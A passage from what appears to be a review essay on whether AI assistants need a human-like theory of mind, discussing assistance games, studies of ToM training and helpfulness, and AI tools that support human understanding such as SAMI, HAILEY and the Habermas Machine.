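Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings, mostly with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues used the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the player's plan. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. In tests with a simulated player, the player working alone completed 71% of the house in 200 actions. With the assistant, the pair completed 80%, and the player needed only 158 actions. Human players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant could learn from a single correction. For example, after it had built the walls too high, a player broke one block and the assistant removed the rest of the extra layer.

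This is good evidence that inferring a goal from behaviour can help. But a house has a fixed plan, every move towards it is visible, and a misplaced block is easy to remove. Mara may not have decided what she wants from Jonas, and she can't unsend a message.

### Asking, scripts and common ground

The asking example supports the claim that a helper needs to know what someone wants, but it doesn't support acting on an inference, which is what the emulation option means. The assistant does best by using its inference to choose a question and letting Mara answer it. To do this, it needs to represent her mind well enough to see that she might want either of two things, but it doesn't need to infer correctly which one she wants.

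Much everyday help requires even less. van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025), in *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI*, list four misconceptions among AI researchers, including the belief that every social interaction requires theory of mind. They describe a man in a hot office whose colleague asks him to open the window. He gets up at once, because that is what people do when a colleague asks. On the way, he notices that she is sitting closer to the window than he is and begins to wonder why she asked him. He was following a script until then, and started reasoning about her mind when the script no longer fitted.

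Van der Meulen and colleagues recommend that AI systems rely on scripts by default and reason about mental states only when they need to. They cite evidence that people work this way most of the time, because reasoning about minds takes effort and often goes wrong. Machines can also do well without such reasoning. A program that learned the negotiation game Coloured Trails from records of human play did about as well as an earlier program that explicitly modelled its opponent's reasoning. The chess program Maia, trained on human games, correctly predicts a person's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options, without representing what the player is thinking.

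This is a serious objection to the premise as it stands, but a weaker version of the premise survives. A script for opening windows works because people who ask for an open window nearly always want one. Whoever learns or writes the script has already considered what people want, so the helper doesn't have to work it out each time. But something still has to detect when the script doesn't fit. If Mara asked for "a polite reminder about dinner", a standard template would do, unless she added that she was sick of being ignored. A system that followed the template anyway would miss the main thing she had told it.

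Familiarity can also replace inference. In a cooperative counting task that van der Meulen and colleagues describe, partners had to think about each other to find a strategy, but once they had one they could stop. A theoretical result in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) points the same way. The paper studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds and learn as they go, and measures their shortfall against a benchmark of about 63% of the best possible result. Over T rounds, the total shortfall grows roughly as T to the power ¾. If the two agree at the start on how the person's actions will signal what the assistant should do, it grows only as the square root of T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the shortfall would be 100 instead of 1,000. An assistant that agreed with Mara on what "make it softer" means could do much less guessing about her.

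### What better theory of mind might add

Street expects benefits well beyond interpreting requests. A system that could detect a user's distress might adopt a more sympathetic tone. If it could infer what the user already knew, it might leave out the familiar parts of an explanation and simplify the rest, as a good teacher does. It might also respond with more empathy, by which Street means understanding how someone feels without necessarily feeling it oneself. She thinks this could be useful in elderly care, education and psychological support.

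Her proposals for groups are more ambitious. Developers often train models on broad principles. For example, an early version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks for responses that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". A model might apply such a vague principle better if it could predict how an answer would affect different people's thoughts and feelings. It might advise a co-writer to make a comment more conciliatory if the others were likely to take it badly. It could also give better moral advice. Street imagines an assistant telling someone that a friend who accidentally left them off an invitation list may not deserve a grudge, which is close to what Mara needs to hear about Jonas.

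All of these benefits depend on accurate inferences, and Street adds that accuracy isn't enough. Some users want to harm others, and a system that understood them perfectly should still refuse to help. Others want agreement now, even when it undermines something they care about more. Her example is a voter who hopes to choose the best candidate for her community but prefers answers that don't challenge her political biases. Mental states also change quickly, so a system that follows them closely may soon stop serving the user's lasting interests. Accurate inference also makes manipulation easier and attachment to the system more likely.

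Theory of mind also helps people compete. Street cites studies of children in which the ringleaders among bullies were better at it than their followers, their victims or the victims' defenders. In simulated negotiations, agents that could nest more mental states ("I think that you think that I think") beat those that could nest fewer, up to five levels. A system with this ability could get Mara a better outcome in an argument with Jonas at his expense, and whether that is better help depends on whether Jonas's interests count too.

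A system that has to take both of them into account faces a problem that better inference can't solve. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends assistance games to a machine that serves several people with different goals. Results from voting theory suggest that people may then have reason to misrepresent what they want. Mara and Jonas might each exaggerate their hurt to get a message drafted in their favour. The paper examines a case where people reveal their preferences by choosing among options whose consequences they have to live with. Pretending then has a downside for them, which reduces the temptation. Street adds that if an AI settles disputes using feelings it has inferred and nobody has stated, the group will find it hard to judge whether the settlement was fair.

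### Whether improving theory of mind improves help

Evidence from people gives some support to the premise that better theory of mind leads to better help. David Engel and colleagues found in 2014 that groups whose members scored higher on a theory-of-mind test did better on a range of tasks, even when they communicated only in writing. The closest equivalent for AI is *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether methods that raise models' scores on theory-of-mind tests also make the models more helpful in conversation.

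The researchers tested four methods. Two only change the instructions. "Foresee and reflect" tells the model to work out the user's underlying goal and likely next questions before answering. "Perspective-taking" tells it to consider what the user knows, wants and may have misunderstood, and to fit the answer to that. The other two retrain the model on stories about who knows what. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on correct answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for reaching them. The researchers rewrote the stories so that one character was "I", to make them more like conversation. They applied the methods to GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, but couldn't use reinforcement learning on GPT-4o.

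The researchers then simulated two kinds of conversation. In one, the user had a definite task, such as solving a maths or physics problem, editing a document or writing code. In the other, the user wanted counselling or emotional support. The table gives each unmodified model's score and the range of scores for its modified versions. ChatBench measures how often the conversation reached the right answer to a question in maths, physics or moral reasoning. The support scores are ratings, nearly all between 5.5 and 8.5.

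| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, modified | Llama | Llama, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBench, correct answers | 83.2% | 82.6–83.4% | 71.4% | 69.6–71.0% |
| Counselling, overall | 7.37 | 7.40–7.58 | 7.37 | 7.36–7.49 |
| Counselling, ethics | 6.24 | 6.28–6.47 | 5.85 | 5.50–5.80 |
| Emotional support, overall | 7.36 | 7.42–7.54 | 7.45 | 7.39–7.53 |
| Emotional support, ethics | 6.11 | 6.20–6.32 | 5.92 | 5.52–6.08 |

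No method produced a statistically significant improvement on the tasks with a definite goal, including editing and coding. Llama did significantly worse at physics after supervised fine-tuning, by 6.6 percentage points. Gains in counselling and emotional support were small, and were most reliable for GPT-4o with changed instructions. Both kinds of retraining significantly lowered Llama's ethics ratings in both settings, and reinforcement learning lowered them most. GPT-4o's ethics ratings didn't fall under any method.

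Gong and colleagues also recruited 100 people online. Each chose a problem that mattered to them, such as a crisis at work or academic pressure, and discussed it over three rounds. In each round they ranked unlabelled replies from different versions of one model, and the conversation continued from their favourite. They slightly preferred the versions with changed instructions, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. Agreement between participants, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.015 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Llama. The researchers suggest that the gains may have been too small for users to notice and that people want different things from such conversations.

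How much this counts against the premise depends on how much the methods improved theory of mind. They raised GPT-4o's accuracy on one test, adapted from HiToM, by only two or three percentage points, from 49%, which is unlikely to transform its conversation. The Llama model trained by reinforcement learning provides better evidence. Its accuracy on another test of false beliefs rose from 61% to 81%, yet it helped no more with maths or physics, its ethics ratings fell furthest, and participants ranked it first less often than the unmodified model. It may have learned to solve puzzles about who saw what, a skill of little use in helping someone who can't sleep. Both models are now old, and a stronger one might benefit more from the same training.

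Training on users' replies instead of stories has given better results. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to predict how the user would respond to each draft it wrote. The model revises a draft before showing it if it predicts that the user will be dissatisfied. During training, it compares its predictions with the user's actual replies. Its accuracy on maths problems solved in conversation was 79.6%, compared with 74.1% for a model trained by standard reinforcement learning. Coding and writing improved too, and adding the prediction training reduced the number of replies users had to make by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

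This is the best evidence so far that anticipating a user can make an assistant more useful at practical tasks. However, the "users" were a larger model from the same Qwen family as the assistant, and may have been easier for it to predict than people would be. The assistant also learned to predict what the user would say, which it could do without representing what the user believes or wants. The study is therefore clearer evidence for better prediction of users than for better theory of mind.

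Zeng and colleagues also found that encouraging the assistant to ask more questions lowered its scores on all three kinds of task. This is consistent with the calculation about Mara, where the question took little effort to answer, the assistant was quite unsure, and only she had the answer. An assistant that asks when it could have worked out the answer burdens the user and gains nothing. Zeng and colleagues make the same distinction. If a draft ignores something the user has already said, the assistant can predict the complaint and fix the draft. But when only the user has the missing information, a predicted reply is a guess, and revising based on it makes the assistant overconfident.

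### What designers would build

An everyday product that tried to know its users' minds would need a great deal of information. In *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran design sessions with 26 people who build AI products in the United States. Each pair, made up of an engineer and a designer or user researcher, redesigned a system that had misread someone. In one scenario, a trip-planning assistant proposes an itinerary to three friends. Two agree excitedly and the third says nothing, but the assistant books everything. In another, a tired man jokingly tells his companion chatbot "Kill me now!!" and it calls the emergency services.

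Wang and colleagues drew three recommendations from these designs. A system should interpret people in their social setting, track changes in their mental states, and allow for differences between individuals, since silence or a raised voice can mean different things in different people. To do this, most pairs combined two to five kinds of data, from a list that included facial expressions, tone of voice, heart rate, health records and social media. One pair gave the trip planner access to Lily's photo albums and private messages in case she had bad memories of the destination.

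The participants were uneasy about what they had designed. One observed that "if Lily is my friend, I could just ask her". Another pair had the assistant infer from Lily's medical information that she was reluctant to travel, and suggest a different plan. They then realised that the assistant couldn't explain the suggestion to the group without revealing her condition, so it would have to hide its real reason or invent another. In many of the designs, the system offered a suggestion or asked for confirmation instead of acting on what it inferred, because the participants expected it to be wrong sometimes.

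The researchers had written the scenarios to illustrate failures of theory of mind and had taught the participants to think of it as inference, so the study can't show that such products need inference. The participants still kept returning to asking and confirming, which is more notable because the setup favored inference. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid building a separate mind-reading feature and work with the signals a product already receives. They would still use inference, but in small steps that the user can correct. If someone keeps shaking their phone, for instance, the assistant might ask whether they need help and learn from the response.

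### Whether the ability should be human-like

The best reason for giving AI a human-like theory of mind, rather than letting it understand users in its own way, is that people would then understand the system in return. They have had a lifetime's practice at predicting other people and could apply it to a machine that reasoned as people do. Van der Meulen and colleagues recognise this as one of two ways to help users understand a system. The other is to teach users how the system works, so that they acquire a "theory of AI mind". They consider the human-like approach much harder because it requires a thorough understanding of how to emulate the human brain.

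Van der Meulen and colleagues advise designers "Do not fake it", warning against the shortcut of making a system seem human without making it reason like one. A human voice or face leads users to assume that the machine shares the experiences behind human understanding, such as needing food or perceiving the world through a body. When it doesn't, users will make wrong predictions about it and have no reason to suspect they are wrong. This fairly describes the risk with present chatbots.

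A second argument for making AI human-like concerns moral judgement. People are more likely to think someone acted intentionally if the outcome was bad. A system with the same tendency would agree with its users more often about what people intended. But Street doubts that this is always desirable, since intention affects how much blame a person deserves, in law as well as in private life. Mara's disappointment has already led her to believe, wrongly, that Jonas is ignoring her on purpose, and an assistant that reasoned as she does would confirm the mistake.

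Alon and colleagues, who edited *ToM4AI 2026*, raise the doubt more generally. They write that human theory of mind developed under pressures that machines don't face, such as the risk of being cast out by a group, the need for companionship and the prospect of death. It is unclear whether engineers could reproduce its benefits without equivalent pressures. Alon and colleagues also ask whether engineers should try. They suggest that AI is a new and strange kind of technology, and that building it on different principles might discourage people from treating it as human and avoid some harms to which human minds are prone. This suggestion is in tension with their defence of human biases in the same note.

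The two positions are compatible if a system needs to know about human biases but doesn't need to have them. GPT-5 came close to this in the violin test, where it predicted a human error that it didn't make. Such a system could warn Mara that people who feel hurt tend to see intention where there was none, which would help her more than a system that shared the tendency. The doubters have the better case here, and the premise that AI's theory of mind should resemble the human one fails if it means copying how people reason, including their mistakes.

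*Mutual Theory of Mind for Human-AI Communication* (Wang and Goel, 2024) makes a more modest version of the argument. It argues that people understand each other because each can correct the other's picture of them, and that communication with AI should work the same way. The paper describes three stages. First, the system interprets the user from what the user says and does. The user then recognises that interpretation in the system's response, and forms a view of what the system can do and how it interprets them. If the interpretation is wrong, the user objects, and the system revises it and tells the user what has changed. The framework answers much of the editors' doubt because it copies the exchange between people and leaves open how the machine reasons.

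The assistant might begin by telling Mara that she seems to want to make up with Jonas. If she replied that she first wants to know why he didn't answer, it would revise its draft and explain the change. Mara would also learn something about the assistant, for example that it has only her account of Jonas and can't tell what he is thinking. Georgia Tech's SAMI already does the assistant's part of this when it corrects a student's location and explains the correction.

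The arrangement depends on users recognising a mistake and objecting to it, and they don't always do so. Wang and Goel interviewed 20 students and surveyed another 198, giving each a personality description that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had written the descriptions themselves and made some deliberately wrong. Some interviewees who received a false description decided that there was some truth in it. Others blamed themselves for the error or readily forgave the AI. In the survey, students' prior knowledge of AI affected how much a wrong description changed their trust in it.

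Wang and Goel have also tested whether a system could detect what users think of it. They ran a virtual teaching assistant for ten weeks in an online class of about 376 students, and asked the students every two weeks how intelligent, likeable and human-like it seemed. The wording of the students' questions was related to these ratings, with wordier questions, for example, going with lower ratings. A system might use such signs to notice when a user expects too much of it and correct that impression. But it would then be making another inference about the user's mind, and the user would need to be able to correct that one too.

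## How AI can help people understand each other

Some systems built to support human social interaction introduce strangers to each other, some suggest kinder replies, and others draft statements that a divided group might accept. Most of these systems model someone's mind, though not always the user's.

| What the system does | Whose mind it models | Who sees the result | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
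| Introduces people | Both people, as lists of interests | Each of them | Either of them |
| Suggests a reply | Mainly the recipient | The writer | The writer |
| Offers practice | An invented person | The user | The user, later, with someone else |
| Helps opponents talk | The other side, and sometimes the user | The user | The user |
| Mediates in a group | Every member | The whole group | The group, by endorsing or criticising |
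| Labels social cues | Whoever the user is looking at | The user | The user |

In each case a person decides what to do, though the decision is sometimes no more than a click.

### Introducing people

Georgia Tech built SAMI, an AI agent, for online students who rarely meet. *Co-Designing AI Agents to Support Social Connectedness Among Online Learners* (Wang, Jing and Goel, 2022) describes classes of 200 to 1,000 people, many of whom have full-time jobs. A student would have to read through a forum full of introductions to find someone with similar interests.

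SAMI does this reading for students who opt in. *Challenges for the Design of Social AI Agents* (Hoffmann and Ahmadzadeh Siyahrood, 2025) describes how it compares a student's introduction with those of others who have opted in and suggests five people. The student can click on a name, read that person's post and write to them. The details SAMI extracts reveal almost nothing about what anyone believes or feels. Both people in a match have agreed to take part, which is rarely true when an AI helps one person deal with another.

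In the volume edited by Alon and colleagues, Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel explain how SAMI corrects a mistake such as the mix-up between Seoul and Atlanta. One layer of the system sorts posts by type, extracts the details, stores them and finds matches. A second layer holds a description of those steps. When the student objects, it identifies the disputed detail and the step that went wrong, in this case extraction. It then looks up the right repair in a library and applies it.

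In a test on 20 cases based on real mistakes, the method completed the revision in 15. The library was built from errors seen in use, so it may have no repair for a new kind of error. The method also relies on the student to notice the mistake, which is easy when it is about a city but would be much harder when it is about a trait such as shyness.

There is less evidence on whether SAMI reduces isolation. The developers' paper, *SAMI*, relies on student surveys. *Understanding the Design Space of AI-Mediated Social Interaction in Online Learning* draws on interviews with 26 students and reports that SAMI eased some of their difficulties but raised concerns about privacy and control. Neither surveys nor interviews can show how the same students would have fared without SAMI.

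Hoffmann and Ahmadzadeh Siyahrood list ways SAMI could make isolation worse. It works in public forums, so everyone can see which students have no matches, including those who just forgot to opt in. An algorithm that seeks the best overall result for a class might give 90% of students a great match and 10% a terrible one. Some matched students never reply. Students also worried about what others would do with their information, and one older student didn't want to go around "harassing random undergrads".

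The designers also worried about paternalism. If a student refuses to talk to anyone of another race, SAMI can either help the student avoid other groups or overrule the request, and the designers were comfortable with neither. Another student, who had been too shy even to post under their own name, wanted SAMI to start the conversation as well. That might well have helped, but the student would have had less practice starting conversations unaided.

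AI can also encourage people to contact those they already know. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* describes ElliQ, a companion robot that prompts its users to contact their loved ones. Mara might have needed only a suggestion that she call Jonas. But because ElliQ is itself a companion, it may also replace some of the contact it encourages.

### Suggesting a better reply

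HAILEY is a writing aid for volunteers who answer distressed strangers online. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations in Text-based Peer-to-Peer Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 test of it with 300 users of TalkLife, a peer-support platform. If someone posts that their job is getting more stressful every day and a volunteer drafts "Don't worry! I'm there for you," HAILEY might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding a question about whether the person has talked to their boss. The volunteer can accept, rework or ignore the changes.

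The researchers randomly assigned 139 volunteers to write with HAILEY and 161 to write without it. Everyone first received basic training in empathy and then answered ten real posts, none about suicide or self-harm. Other TalkLife users who compared the replies found the assisted one more empathic 46.9% of the time, the unassisted one more empathic 37.4% of the time, and the two equal in the remaining cases. A program that scores expressed empathy from 0 to 6 gave the assisted replies an average of 1.77 and the others 1.48. The difference was largest among volunteers who said they found such replies hard to write, who averaged 1.74 with HAILEY and 1.25 without it.

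Sharma and colleagues report the overall gain as 19.6%, which is correct but sounds larger than 0.29 of a point on a seven-level scale. Volunteers in the trial who had no AI help scored 0.37 higher than the TalkLife users who had originally replied to the same posts, whose replies averaged 1.11. That difference is larger than the gain from AI help. Some of it probably reflects the kind of person who joins such a study, but some may be due to the training, which a platform could offer without any AI.

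HAILEY worked only from the stranger's post and the volunteer's draft. Some volunteers complained that its suggestions implied they had been through the same trouble as the stranger. To fix this, Sharma and colleagues propose personalising the suggestions, which would require a model of the volunteer. A system built only to support a conversation between two people can therefore need a model of both.

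The people who wrote the original posts never saw the replies. The researchers had good reason to keep an experiment away from people in distress, but this meant the trial measured how empathic the wording seemed to bystanders. The original posters might also have cared where the words came from. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) note in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* that people feel less heard when they think a reply came from AI than when they think a comparable one came from a person.

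### Practising difficult conversations

People who practise with an AI before a conversation still use their own words in it. Kumar and colleagues had 968 participants hold 2,904 conversations in which they offered support to a language model playing someone with trouble at work or in their private life. Participants reported feeling empathy but consistently failed to express it. Personalised feedback from an AI coach significantly increased the empathy they expressed, without making their replies more alike.

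This is some of the best evidence for the support option, because it shows a problem that coaching can solve. If people already feel concern but express it badly, they don't need a machine to feel or infer anything on their behalf. Mara may care a great deal about Jonas and still send him a message that reads as an accusation. However, a language model played the person in trouble, so the experiment doesn't show whether a real friend would have felt better supported.

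Counsellors in training have used similar tools. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) describes a randomised study in which more than 90 novices practised with simulated patients on a platform called CARE. One group only practised, while the other also received AI feedback. The study had no group without AI, so it can isolate the effect of the feedback but can't compare AI practice with ordinary practice.

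*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) reports on CARE's use in a graduate psychotherapy course. In this micro-randomised trial, researchers randomly assigned each student a way to review a practice session, choosing afresh each time instead of once at the start. Students who received the AI's suggestions debated whether their own responses had been better instead of simply adopting the suggestions. That is encouraging, but these were psychotherapy students on a course that asked them to reflect on their approach. Mara, alone with a coach and already upset, might be more easily swayed.

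Practising with an invented character avoids the need to model a real third party. But if Mara asks to rehearse with "Jonas", the AI would have to simulate her brother from her account of him. Since she believes he is ignoring her, she might end up practising for a quarrel he doesn't want.

### Helping opponents talk

In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested changes to people's messages during an argument. In October 2022 they recruited 1,574 people in the United States and paired those who disagreed about gun laws. In some pairs, one person had an assistant based on GPT-3. Before certain messages were sent, it offered three alternative versions. One restated the partner's point, another acknowledged that people could legitimately see the matter differently, and the third was simply more polite.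 Users could send any of these, edit them or keep the original. They accepted a suggestion about two-thirds of the time.

The benefits went mainly to the person without the assistant. Partners of assisted users rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they felt "heard and understood". They also became more willing to respect their political opponents, by 2.5 points on average and about 6 in full-length conversations. The assisted users became more respectful too, but didn't find the conversation any better. The assistant had no detectable effect on anyone's views about guns, which Argyle and colleagues found reassuring. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no lasting effect.

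The partner felt understood, but it is less clear whether the user understood the partner. GPT-3 could accurately restate the main point of a message about hunting rifles, leaving the user only to press a button. She may have learned something from reading the restatement, but the experiment didn't test whether she could describe her partner's position afterwards.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2025) examines what happens when people can leave a discussion they dislike. The 711 participants discussed a political topic in groups of three or four, over four three-minute rounds, and could switch groups after each round. In one version, GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the user's stance. In another, it also considered the other group members' stances.

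The researchers measured how much people sorted into groups with others who agreed with them, on a scale from −1 to 1. The version that considered everyone's stance reduced this sorting by 0.135. The version that considered only the user's stance did not significantly change sorting compared with no assistance, and it increased the distance in opinion between groups. Only about 6% of participants changed their stance at any point, so the main effect came from people's choices about whom to talk to.

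The two versions had different instructions as well as different information. In the first, the model was told to reinforce the user's stance "even if it is divisive", while in the second it was told to look for common ground and use a cooperative tone. The gain could have come from the tone, the extra information or both, so it doesn't show that a system has to model other people as well as its user to bring them together.

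Huq and colleagues partly address this with another group, who saw the cooperative advice on screen but got no suggested messages. The advice alone had no detectable effect on sorting. However, they ran that group in May 2026, about nine months after the main experiment, and people may not have followed the advice. When participants used a suggested message, they sent it unchanged 96% of the time. This makes the suggestions effective at changing a conversation, but it is weak evidence that the senders had considered anyone else's point of view.

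### Finding common ground in a group

The Habermas Machine, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), writes statements for a whole group. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. About five people each write a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The machine uses these predictions to simulate an election among the statements. Participants then rank the leading statements themselves, criticise the winner and receive revised versions to rank again.

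Suppose five neighbours disagree about closing their street to cars, and the machine has three drafts. Draft A would close the street, B would close it at weekends and C would leave it open. The predicted rankings are:

- two neighbours: A, then B, then C
- two neighbours: C, then B, then A
- one neighbour: B, then A, then C

Only one person ranks B first, but three of the five prefer it to A, and a different three prefer it to C. The machine uses the Schulze method, a voting rule that always elects a draft that beats every other draft head to head, so B wins. Counting only first choices would have produced a tie between the two extremes, A and C.

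*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that the system uses rankings because scores for how strongly people feel reward exaggeration. Mara and Jonas would be tempted to exaggerate too if an AI settled their dispute by comparing their hurt. The paper also reports that the simulated election contributed more than any other component to statements that people endorsed. The support system with the most impressive results therefore owes much of its success to predicting what each individual will prefer.

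The researchers compared the machine with people by training one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and offering them a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals and wrote somewhat shorter statements, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

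In the main experiments, groups moved towards agreement, and the gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question widened by about eight points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. The first statements weighted minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised statements gave those opinions somewhat more weight. Even so, opinion moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. An online citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the United Kingdom, produced similar results.

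In one comparison, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and their level of agreement didn't change. Groups that used the machine moved closer together, although their members had encountered each other's views only through its statements. Hearing one another directly is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for people to come to agree.

Critics have questioned whether agreement was the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several objections published in 2025. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself never said deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the voting method each favour a particular idea of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in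 Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of democratic debate.

The machine's developers accept part of this. They acknowledge that private mediation leaves out body language and the chance to form relationships, and that people may endorse a statement as a fair record of a disagreement that remains. Volpe makes a good objection to the machine's training target, but it doesn't rule out the method. Designers could still collect opinions privately and have the machine describe the dispute accurately instead of writing the most popular statement.

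*LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) reports two randomised trials of a bot that adds arguments a group hasn't yet considered. The bot broadened the discussion even when it was labelled as AI. It needs a record of what people have said but hardly any model of the people themselves.

It may be easier for an AI mediator to calm a dispute than to settle it. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compared AI mediation, human mediation and no mediation across 164 disputes. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on the study's measure after the AI mediator sent a message, and didn't fall significantly in the other two conditions. But the deadlock rate didn't differ significantly among the three.

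*Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which ought to worry those who think AI should only support human interaction. It identifies human attention as the remaining bottleneck in mediation, because participants still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. Using representatives would allow far more people to take part, in a sense, but the people themselves would no longer be talking to each other. If Mara's representative and Jonas's agreed on a date for dinner, the misunderstanding about the invitation might never come up.

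### Reading social cues

Superpower Glass was a program for Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a small camera and display. Developers at Stanford designed it for autistic children. It classified the facial expressions of people the wearer looked at and gave cues about their emotions. The first home study, *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, followed 14 families, 12 of which noticed more eye contact. The children also became better at recognising emotions, but the study had no control group.

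A randomised trial followed, with 71 children aged 6 to 12 who all received standard behavioural therapy, according to Medical Xpress' *Digital intervention ups socialization in children with autism* (2019). Forty of them were also given the glasses to use in 20-minute sessions. Chief Healthcare Executive's *Superpower Glass Improves Socialization in Children with Autism* reports an average gain of 4.58 points on the socialisation part of the Vineland scale, where about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. This improvement is modest but worthwhile. However, the scale relies on caregivers' accounts of everyday behaviour, and the families knew which children had the glasses.

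More recent trials have mostly taught social skills in separate sessions instead of labelling faces during an encounter. HealthDay's *Robot-Assisted Therapy Beneficial for Children With Autism* (2026) describes the first of two trials by Daniel David and colleagues, in which 12 clinic sessions with a robot produced results equivalent to those of conventional treatment in 69 young children. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development*, a review of randomised trials, includes a study by Koegel and colleagues in which AI-based training improved the empathetic responses of autistic adolescents and adults.

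Of all these systems, the glasses came closest to inferring a third party's mental state, but they relied on limited evidence. A label such as "happy" describes an expression, which may not match what the person feels. If Jonas smiled at Mara while worrying about the price of his train ticket, the software would give her the wrong answer, and she might trust it because it came from a machine. The glasses also taught children to read their relatives' faces but gave the relatives no equivalent help in reading the children.

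### Whether anyone measured mutual understanding

Most of these trials measured whether people felt understood, or something further removed from understanding, rather than whether they were understood. Sharma and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues measured the empathy people expressed in words. Argyle and colleagues asked participants whether they felt understood. The Habermas Machine's developers measured endorsement and agreement, and Huq and colleagues recorded who stayed in a group with whom. The emotion-recognition results for Superpower Glass do concern accuracy, but only in recognizing expressions, not in identifying what a particular person believes or wants.

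To test directly whether an AI helps two people understand each other, researchers could ask each person what the other thinks and compare the answer with what the other reports. Suppose Mara guesses that Jonas's annoyance with her is 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, but Jonas rates it 1, so her error is 5. If she guesses 2 after an exchange that the AI helped with, and Jonas's rating hasn't changed, her error has fallen to 1 and she understands him better. If she still guesses 6 but reports a warmer conversation, the AI has improved the conversation but not her understanding. Jonas would also guess how annoyed Mara is with him, because one person's understanding can improve without the other's.

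None of these trials reports such a comparison, though several could have added it with little extra work. Argyle and colleagues already had both partners' views on gun laws, and Huq and colleagues had every participant's stance on a seven-point scale. Tessler and colleagues came closest. They trained the Habermas Machine to predict how each participant would rank a set of statements and had the real rankings to check it against, but they didn't ask participants to predict one another's rankings.

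## The argument for limiting AI to supporting people

Trials of supporting tools haven't shown that they make people understand each other more accurately. The case for preferring them therefore rests partly on what people lose when a machine does the understanding. It has four premises:

1. Being understood by a person has a value that an accurate response from a system lacks.
2. AI that does the understanding itself displaces contact between people.
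3. Supporting tools increase understanding between people.
4. Support avoids the modelling of minds that raises ethical concern.

If all four hold, designers should limit AI to supporting people. The special value of being understood by a person is a reason to restrict AI only if AI makes that understanding less likely. Otherwise, Mara could have both an assistant that infers she is hurt and a brother who understands why.

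Several writers hold this position or a similar one. Landes and Everett state it in the title of a forthcoming chapter, *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) argue that nobody can be friends with an AI and that trying to fix loneliness with technology is misguided. In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, the philosopher Valerie Tiberius warns that a chatbot that never causes its user any grief prepares them poorly for friendship with people.

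*The Precautionary Approach to AI*, an essay that Philosophy News republished from the blog of the American Philosophical Association, is more moderate. It argues that AI should have only the human-like qualities its function requires, and that developers should justify any others. This would rule out a chatbot that claims to be Mara's friend, but it might well permit one that infers she is hurt, if its function is to help her write to someone who has upset her.

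### Accuracy and being understood

*Being Understood* (Dishaw, 2024) helps to explain what an accurate AI system might leave out, though it doesn't discuss AI. In its main example, Ava tells her spouse Mia that she has decided to leave her job of twenty years because it has become dull and she fears it makes no difference to the world. Mia replies that Ava is having a midlife crisis, as people her age often do. Mia may be right, and may even be able to work out what Ava would have decided if Ava were single or had been in the job for only ten years. Ava can still reasonably feel that Mia hasn't understood her, because a statistical tendency among people her age isn't one of her reasons for leaving.

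Mia would do no better by simply believing everything Ava said, because she would only be repeating Ava's own beliefs to her, and Ava would be as alone with the decision as before. Mia doesn't have to agree with her, either. Dishaw proposes that understanding someone's decision means understanding why she made it by seeing her reasons as good, as she does, whether or not one believes they are. A mentor who no longer cares much about professional success can understand a young scholar who does, because he remembers how important it once seemed.

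On this account, being understood is valuable because another person independently reaches an accurate view of you. Mia would get Ava right in her own thoughts instead of repeating Ava's. Dishaw calls this a way of being more fully with another person.

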